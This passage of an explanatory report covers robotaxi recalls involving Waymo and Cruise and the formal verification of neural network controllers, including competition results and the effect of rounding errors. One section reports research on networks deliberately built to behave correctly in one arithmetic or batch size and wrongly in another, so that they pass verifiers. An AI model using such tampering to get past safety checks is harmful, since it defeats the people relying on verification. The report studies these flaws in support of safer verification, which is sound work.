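Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing is unlikely to reveal anything that rare. Engineers could have found it more easily by asking what happens if the car pulls over with a person underneath, and staging that case with a dummy. Leveson's warning about hindsight applies to that test too, because it is easier to think of after the collision.

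### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

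Waymo gave its explanation in a recall report filed in December, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes wrongly determined that the car was impeding the bus.

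"Keep out of the way of buses" and "wait while the stop arm is out" are both reasonable requirements, but Waymo had no effective rule for which should take priority. This apparently hadn't caused trouble with the older prediction method, because the software didn't then classify a waiting car as impeding the bus. As with Ariane 5, the faulty assumption was in a part that nobody had changed. Testing the new predictor by itself might not have revealed the problem, since the predictor could have become more accurate on average.

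Waymo's fix made the cars prioritise waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. This repairs the requirement, and it should work even if the predictor keeps making the same mistake, as long as the car recognises the bus and its signals. The release also included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

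Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

The violations continued, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 involved a different failure. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, an employee in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

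The priority rule wouldn't have prevented this, because the car had stopped and then acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The faulty assumption was that the assistant would be right. The car could be required to keep waiting if its own cameras show flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers, but then an assistant couldn't help a car that had mistaken some other vehicle for a school bus. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and hasn't published a probable cause.

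On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. School officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo said it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

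NHTSA's statement is weaker evidence against the fix than it may seem. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If NHTSA counted incidents over nine weeks before the fix and 30 school weeks after it, more than 60% of them would fall after the fix even if the fix had halved the weekly rate. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't work out the actual rates.

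The later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem. In December, Waymo had said only that it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), which could well be true. Waymo's newer claim about citations is encouraging, but it covers a summer with little school traffic, and citations include only the violations that somebody noticed and pursued.

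### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 also came from situations that its cars met on the road. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. This is the clearest requirement fault of the Waymo cases, because the car had detected the hazard but its rules for faster roads didn't make it stop.

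The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo began narrowing the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Narrowing the domain is quick and doesn't require anyone to specify how a car should judge the depth of water, but Waymo has to predict where the floods will be.

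The faults are harder to separate in the recall for construction zones, which covered 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. The "and/or" leaves open whether the software failed to recognise the zone or recognised it but gave priority to another hazard. Both may have happened, since software that detects a closure with low confidence may give it less weight against other hazards.

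Waymo's update dealt with both possibilities. It improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo had stopped or restricted its freeway driving after these events, and it started to resume on 25 June. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips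 nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, and by the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

People at Waymo had presumably thought of construction zones. The need to handle them was obvious, and so was a system requirement such as "don't drive in a closed lane". The requirements lacked detail about which patterns of cones, signs and vehicles count as a closure, and what the car should do when leaving the lane looks dangerous. Engineers can write some of this down in advance, but a trained perception system has to learn the rest from examples, and cars keep encountering arrangements that those examples didn't include.

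Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed lanes, and Rivers notes its claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is about right, the cars could be much safer than average and still have several bad gaps in their requirements, because the gaps concern rare situations. A defender of Waymo could argue that fixing gaps as they are found is how such a system ought to improve. That is reasonable as far as overall risk goes, but less reassuring for a road worker behind the cones, who faces the risk in one of those situations every night. The argument also depends on the fixes working, and the return of the closed-lane incidents after the June update counts against that.

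Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it. A police officer was directing traffic at an intersection, and a Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. A human driver would probably assume that an instruction to stop still applied while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November, before filing the recall.

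## What does a proof about a neural network controller establish?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo learned about these faults from what their cars did on the road, but with some networks, engineers can find faults before the vehicle moves. A trained network is a fixed formula, so people can prove theorems about its outputs that cover infinitely many inputs. How much such a theorem adds to the safety of a car or an aircraft depends on the model of the physical system the network controls, and on whether anyone has written the requirement as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

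### A property of the network alone

Most of these theorems have the form given by Fink, Adiego and colleagues in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the braking network, X could contain every combination of distance and closing speed that leaves less than two seconds before a collision, and Y could contain only the full-braking command.

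A network with two neurons is enough to show how the proofs work. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the step that sets negative sums to zero. The network is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is never negative. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

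- x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged.
- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU turns it into a number between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These limits are correct, but they don't prove the property, because the lower limit, −1, is below 0. The output y can't equal −1, because the first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and the second would have to output 1, which requires x1 to be 1. The intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same inputs.

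Better tools track formulas as well as limits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second ReLU with that line gives y ≥ x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2, so y is at least −1/2. This bound is closer but still too weak for a proof.

The remaining trouble comes from the second ReLU, which could go either way, so the tool splits the problem on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≤ x2, the second ReLU outputs 0. Then y = x1 + x2, which can't be negative.
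- If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU outputs x1 − x2. Then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which can't be negative either.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the property holds. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the tool computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats this on each piece until it has proved all of them or found an input that breaks the property. If the property had been y ≥ 0.1, the tool could have returned x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, where y is 0. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it.

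Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle require checking 2^300 cases. Verifying networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known method is fast on every instance. In practice, good bounds settle most branches early, and much of the field's progress has come from computing better bounds faster, often on graphics chips.

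The usual benchmark for this progress is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires, roughly, that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

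Researchers check four of these ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. A failure is not necessarily dangerous, because some of the properties concern the scores rather than the winning advisory.

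None of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft stay apart, which depends on how they respond to the advice and on the advice that follows a second later.

### Following the whole loop

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that analysing the network alone can't show that the system is safe, because it ignores the feedback loop. To cover the loop, engineers need a model of the plant, usually equations for how positions and speeds change.

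One approach computes reachable sets:

1. Start with the set of all states the system might begin in.
2. Bound the commands that the network can output anywhere in that set.
3. Bound all the states that the plant can reach under those commands before the next decision.
4. Take the result as the new set and go back to step 2.

The set at each step contains every state the modelled system could be in at that time. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe for the period the computation covers. In one benchmark from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for closed-loop tools, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that begins to slow down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. The tool CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that the rear car keeps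 a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof applies only to those five seconds and to a front car that slows down gently under one fixed command, so it doesn't cover an emergency stop.

In another ARCH-COMP problem, VerticalCAS, the result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. In the test scenario, the pilot's aircraft is descending from about 130 feet above another aircraft, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The benchmark allows the pilot a range of accelerations in response to each advisory. Using the same networks and an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the property for a pilot who always picks the middle of the range, but found a violation for one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

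A proof of this specification also doesn't cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. They start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, and the check ends after ten seconds. A violation therefore means that the vertical gap became small while the aircraft were still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, which isn't yet a near miss.

Reachable sets are also loose, as in the two-neuron example, and the looseness builds up from step to step. In an ARCH-COMP spacecraft docking problem, the simulated flights looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to prove anything.

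### Guarantees without a time limit

A barrier certificate can prove that a system is safe without following it step by step. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function on the system's states, with a level that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. If the function's value can never cross that level as the system moves, the system never becomes unsafe.

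The braking car has a simple one. Suppose the car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle, moves at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop. Define

B = v²/(2b) − d,

the distance it needs minus the distance it has. If B is negative when braking starts, the car has enough room. In any collision, d is 0 and B is therefore 0 or more. While the car brakes, its speed falls in such a way that v²/(2b) shrinks at rate v, exactly as fast as d does, so B stays constant. A negative B can never become 0, and the car never hits the obstacle. The argument needs no simulation and has no time limit. The states in which B is negative form an invariant, a set that the system can't leave once it is inside.

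Finding a certificate is harder for a neural network controller than for a car with its brakes fully on. Some researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify it. Samari and colleagues point out that researchers who find no valid certificate have learned nothing about safety, because one may still exist.

### The same proof on a slippery road

A car doesn't start to brake at once. If it keeps its speed for a time t before the brakes take effect, its stopping distance is

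v·t + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second with a delay of half a second, the first term is 10 metres. On a dry road, with b at 8 metres per second squared, the second term is 25 metres and the total is 35. Engineers could therefore prove that a car at this speed avoids a stationary obstacle if the controller commands full braking before the gap falls to 35 metres.

On a slippery road, b might be only 4, which makes the stopping distance 60 metres. A car that follows the same rule travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and has 25 metres left. It reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2·4·25) = √200, or about 14 metres per second (50 km/h). The proof is still correct, because its conclusion is about cars that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and this car couldn't.

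The formula also shows when the two-second rule from the start of the report leaves enough room to stop. A car that brakes when two seconds remain has 2v metres to stop in. With the same half-second delay, that is enough at speeds up to 24 metres per second on the dry road but only up to 12 on the slippery one. The system requirement covered speeds up to 60 km/h, or nearly 17 metres per second, so a correct proof that the network commands full braking below two seconds would support the requirement only on the dry road.

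Engineers could prove safety for a lower b. Under a rule for b = 4, the car has to brake at 60 metres, and under a rule for ice, where b might be 1, at 210 metres. These rules are safer, but on a dry road the car would brake far earlier than necessary, and people might well switch the system off. Engineers could instead let the rule depend on the road's grip, but then the proof assumes that the car estimates the grip correctly.

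The right value of b has to come from measurements of tyres on real roads, because no theorem can supply it. Samari and colleagues write that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable, and that existing models tend to be either simplified or too complicated to use. Engineers can fit a model to recorded data, but the mismatch between the fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify.

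### Turning a proved rule into a test for a network

Control engineers have already proved many rules like the one for the braking car. Teuber and colleagues developed a method, VerSAILLE, that reuses these proofs for networks. For the braking car, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write a control envelope, a description of every action that is allowed in each situation. At 20 metres per second on the dry road, for instance, the car may hold its speed for another half-second only if it could still stop afterwards.
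2. They prove, with a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the car safe for an unlimited time. The proof supplies an invariant, here that the gap is larger than v²/(2b).
3. A tool derives from the envelope a formula that relates measurements to allowed actions.
4. A network verifier checks that, for every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

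At 20 metres per second, the invariant covers all gaps above 25 metres. If the gap is more than 35 metres, the car can hold its speed for half a second and still have more than 25 metres left, so the network may allow this. Between 25 and 35 metres, the network must command full braking. Nobody needs to check gaps below 25 metres, because a car that starts inside the invariant and follows the envelope never has a gap that small at that speed.

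This turns a question about an endless drive into a question about a single decision, in the form "for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y". The envelope's guarantee then applies to the network, however long the trip is. The formula contains v², but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the team also built a tool that handles polynomials. With it, they proved that VerticalCAS is safe for an unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others.

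The formula from step 3 can also serve to override a network while it runs, which doesn't require verifying the network at all.

### What happened when a team tried this on a highway simulator

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to a published case study about a car on a highway. The case study included a written specification and highway-env, an open-source driving simulator for training the network. They modelled a single lane and assumed that the network's car makes a decision at least once in every fixed interval and can always brake with some guaranteed minimum force. The other car may do anything physically possible. They proved that a car within the envelope never crashes, provided it starts with enough room. The proof treats the reaction time and the braking force as symbols, so it holds for any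 values, but someone still has to choose values that are true of the actual car.

The specification and the simulator turned out to define the action "brake" differently. In the specification it slows the car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowered a target speed by one step, and separate software adjusted the actual speed towards that target. If the car was moving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. The team therefore trained a new network that controlled the brakes directly.

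The verifier took 3.6 hours on this network and returned 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network's action was outside the envelope. Simulations started from one point in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. The network's car also crashed in 996 of 1,000 tests in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking force.

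The training conditions explain much of this. The simulator moves the other cars according to a model that physicists designed to study traffic jams, and drivers in that model rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gives the network's car full braking power, so the network learned to drive well without facing emergencies.

In a second attempt, the team made other cars start emergency stops at random, began most training runs in states where a crash was avoidable, and shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with braking cars, but the verification tool found 11,059 regions where it broke the specification. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked.

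These counts aren't accident rates, because the verifier looks for bad states everywhere, including those a car may hardly ever reach. The 1,000 tests suggest that this network doesn't reach them often. The verification did show that avoidable crashes exist and where to find them, so it would be a mistake to treat the clean test record as evidence that there are none.

In 221 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. The simulator caused these crashes by moving the cars forward in coarse time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

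Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They concede that they assumed their own model was correct, and that in other projects the model, rather than the simulator, might be wrong. Their work involved no real car. They found a gap between a specification and a simulator that was supposed to match it, and a real road would presumably have added further discrepancies.

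### How far the tools reached in 2026

The 2026 ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers had twelve problems, and four tools took part. The controllers are small by current standards. Typical ones have two or three layers of 64 neurons, and the docking controller has two layers of 256. The properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. For CORA, one of the tools, the twelve problems break down into 23 tasks. It proved 14, found violations in seven and couldn't decide two. For one of the 14 proofs, about a cart that balances a pole, the CORA team shrank the set of starting states to 40% of its intended width in each direction. The hardest physical system CORA handled was probably a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables, which it verified for five seconds of flight in about half a minute of computation.

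How engineers train a network can greatly affect how long these proofs take. In a problem where a robot has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds for a network trained the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

Tools that analyze the network alone can do much more. Eight teams entered VNN-COMP, the main competition for such tools, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 solved.

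The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size alone is a poor guide to what a proof covers. The table shows the best result on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs that each property covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits (2 to 6 numbers) | 12 of 12 |
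| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of five numbers | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to one photo | 160 of 200 |

The certificates in the first row come closest to a full safety argument, because each proof covers all states within the limits and includes the plant. The networks involved are also among the smallest in the competition. For the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each property concerns slight changes to a single picture.

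Research teams propose the problems behind the 94%, set the time limits and often filter out trivial or hopeless problems, so the figure does not estimate how many properties of real controllers people can prove. Many of the networks also come from training methods that make proofs easier but lower accuracy. For one benchmark, Ladner and colleagues list a classifier that labels 57% of small photos correctly. The verifier could prove for only 35% of the photos that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255.

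Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. To catch false proofs, the organisers have added problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and they hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check. Even a correct tool usually analyses the network in idealised arithmetic, which differs slightly from the arithmetic of the chip that runs it.

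### Why "stops for pedestrians" is hard to state

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural controllers for equipment such as cooling towers. Fink and colleagues give an example requirement that is already nearly a formula: "The temperature must never go above 60 °C". But they describe a process in which a safety engineer, a control engineer and an expert in formal methods pass a requirement back and forth, often several times, until it is precise enough to verify.

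"The car stops for pedestrians" must be made more precise before it can be proved, partly because it doesn't say when the car must stop. Engineers have good tools for specifying timing. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logics, which add words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With one of them, an engineer could write that it is always the case that, if a pedestrian is in the lane within 40 metres, the car's speed reaches zero within four seconds.

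The formula treats "a pedestrian is in the lane" as a basic statement that is either true or false in each state, so somebody has to supply a function that determines which. This is easy in a simulator, which keeps a list of the pedestrians. For a network that reads camera images, the function would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody has such a definition. If engineers used a second network as the function, the proof would show only that the two networks agree, and both might miss the same pedestrian.

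Researchers therefore prove how a network behaves on sets of images that they can define. The most common set contains a photo and every image that differs from it by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses such sets for a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any such change. Checking this property can reveal fragile detectors, but it falls far short of the requirement. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left against a bright wall, some pixels change by far more than the permitted amount, so the proof for the first photo doesn't cover the second. Most of the images the proof does cover contain noise patterns that no camera would produce.

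Another choice is to define the set of inputs by how the camera moves. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel can change when a robot's camera shifts or turns. These sets are more realistic but tiny, allowing, for example, a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

A more ambitious method puts an image generator in front of the network. For one benchmark, researchers trained a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second part of the network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers can treat the two parts as a single network with five inputs and prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. This property is about vehicles rather than pixels, but it covers only the images that the generator can produce. A verifier cannot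 determine whether those include what a real camera sees in fog, or a vehicle of an unusual shape, because that depends on the generator's training data.

The same difficulty arises with text. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers medical questions and people asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proof covers only a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that takes 30 such numbers as input. Each set X is a box around the numbers for one sentence and some rewordings of it. The proof doesn't apply to a wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

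Engineers can also define the property in terms of the perception system's output and prove that the car brakes whenever the software reports a pedestrian in its path. This property involves just a few numbers, so current tools can handle it well. But the proof ensures that the car brakes for every pedestrian in its path only if the software reports every one. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a car verified to follow this rule could still have hit her.

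## Does the proof still hold for the code and chip that run the controller?

Even when a proof covers every relevant input, it is usually about a formula computed with exact real numbers. The car runs a program that approximates this formula, on a chip that stores each number in a limited number of bits. The proof applies to the car only if the approximation is close enough and the surrounding software and the chip work correctly.

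### How rounding can change a decision

Most neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a short string of digits and a power of two. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2^24 and rounding gives 2^24 again.

Suppose the last step of a braking network adds three numbers, and the car brakes if the total is above zero:

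- With exact numbers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1, so the car brakes.
- In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, the total is 0 and the car doesn't brake.
- In 32-bit arithmetic, but subtracting before adding the 1, the total is 1 and the car brakes.
- In 64-bit arithmetic, the total is 1 in either order.

A proof about the exact formula would show that the car brakes, but whether the car actually brakes depends on the number format and the order of addition. Programmers often don't control that order. According to *TAO* (2025), results vary between runs because the software adds numbers in different orders, merges operations and schedules work differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, don't record enough of these details to verify a particular implementation.

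Few networks add numbers of such different sizes. Rounding normally shifts the output very slightly, which matters only if the output was already near a decision boundary.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors can invalidate a proof about a neural network. Jia and Rinard started with pictures for which a tool called MIPVerify had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's label. They darkened each picture until the proof only just succeeded, used the tool to find the altered picture that came closest to changing the label, and then randomly changed its pixels by less than a millionth. They tried 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the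 running network labelled differently, although the tool had proved this impossible. Of these 82 cases, 32 came from a fast method with larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard warned that proving the property for slightly larger input changes than necessary does not guarantee that it holds when the controller runs, because some networks can amplify rounding errors enormously.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, deliberately built networks with extra neurons that compute sums like the one above and, depending on the total, switch the network to wrong labels. One network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics chip when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time, apparently because the batch size changed the order of addition.

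The team ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. All detected the network sensitive to batch size, but none detected the one sensitive to the number format. Some of these tools carefully account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to correctly bound the output under exact arithmetic, and the deployed output can lie outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues don't offer a fix, but they suggest that a verifier could give valid bounds if the deployed program always adds in one known order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules.

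It is less clear how much this matters for a network nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculated without rounding. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the network's top score and any other score can change as the input changes. If every such gap is larger than L·ε, no input change of size ε or less can alter the label.

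On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people normally test, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values caused rounding errors, and 24 of the certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photos, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

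Rounding errors equivalent to a few millionths of the input are a minor concern for a car whose radar is accurate to half a metre. Tampering is more serious, for example if a carmaker accepts a supplier's network because a verifier approved it. The most widely used tools don't protect against this. Murray lists both CORA and α,β-CROWN among those that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires the gap to be larger by that amount. This lowered the share of certified digits only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but it lowered the share of certified colour photos from 46% to 19%, or to 33% with extra measurements made before deployment. The certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use for speed. Murray had a computer check the theory step by step, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified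 Python.

### Putting the errors into the proof

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE, the method that turns a proved control rule into a test for a network, so that its proofs allow for errors. In one example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses its speed v towards the wall once per second. If the robot can't reverse, choosing any v between 0 and p keeps it safe forever when the numbers are exact, because it can't travel past the wall before choosing again. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only safe speed is 0, and any error in the wrong direction makes it push into the wall. Slowing down earlier doesn't solve this, because repeated errors may still move the robot forward and it can't back away.

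If the robot can reverse, it can correct for errors. One of the controllers they verified is

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10).

At the wall, p is 0 and v is −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reads 0.25 too far, the formula gives about −0.26. If the motor then adds an error of 0.25 towards the wall, the robot still moves away at about 0.01. The team proved that sensor and motor errors of up to 0.25 never cause a collision anywhere between two walls 100 units apart. If the formula used 10 instead of 9.5, the robot would stand still at the wall, and any motor error towards the wall would cause a collision.

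For a neural network, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers set limits on the errors in sensing, computing and carrying out a command.
2. They check that the control rule always leaves at least one action that is safe under every error within the limits. The paper describes this as a game in which a good Demon chooses the action and a bad Angel chooses the errors.
3. A network verifier checks that the network's own choice is always safe under those errors.
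4. Another tool, Daisy, decides how many bits each number in the program needs to keep the rounding within the limit.

Daisy's version of the robot controller needed at most 17 bits per number instead of 32 and ran in 30 clock cycles instead of 68. However, rounding and motor errors share the same allowance of 0.25, so an engineer who uses all of it to save bits has to assume that the motor adds no error.

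The method exposed a weakness in an existing proof about cruise control. The proof's rule let a car approach as long as braking at exactly its maximum force would avoid a crash, so a car that braked even slightly less hard could crash. The team changed the rule and verified a network with more than 12,000 parameters against it. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from about two minutes to nine. They also verified two VerticalCAS networks, which choose among a few fixed advisories. Rounding can still change the chosen advisory near a boundary, but the proof shows that this happens only where both choices are safe.

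The error limits are still assumptions about the hardware. The result also relies on Daisy, the team's scripts for preparing Daisy's input and output, and a commercial compiler that turns the program into a circuit.

### Controllers that are already circuits

Jia and Rinard suggested avoiding rounding problems by restricting a network to a coarse grid of values, so that the verifier and the running network can agree exactly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that take this idea further. Training produces a logic circuit, which engineers can load onto a configurable chip. The circuit compares each measurement with a series of thresholds, producing a list of yes-or-no answers. Small lookup tables combine these answers six at a time, and each table stores one bit for each of the 64 possible combinations. The circuit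 then determines the action by counting how many of the final tables output 1.

The circuit only compares, looks up and counts, so its output doesn't depend on rounding or on the order of addition. Its thresholds divide all possible situations into a finite grid of cells, and the controller takes the same action everywhere within a cell. A verifier can read off each cell's action exactly, so it analyses the same function that the circuit computes, although it still has to approximate the physics.

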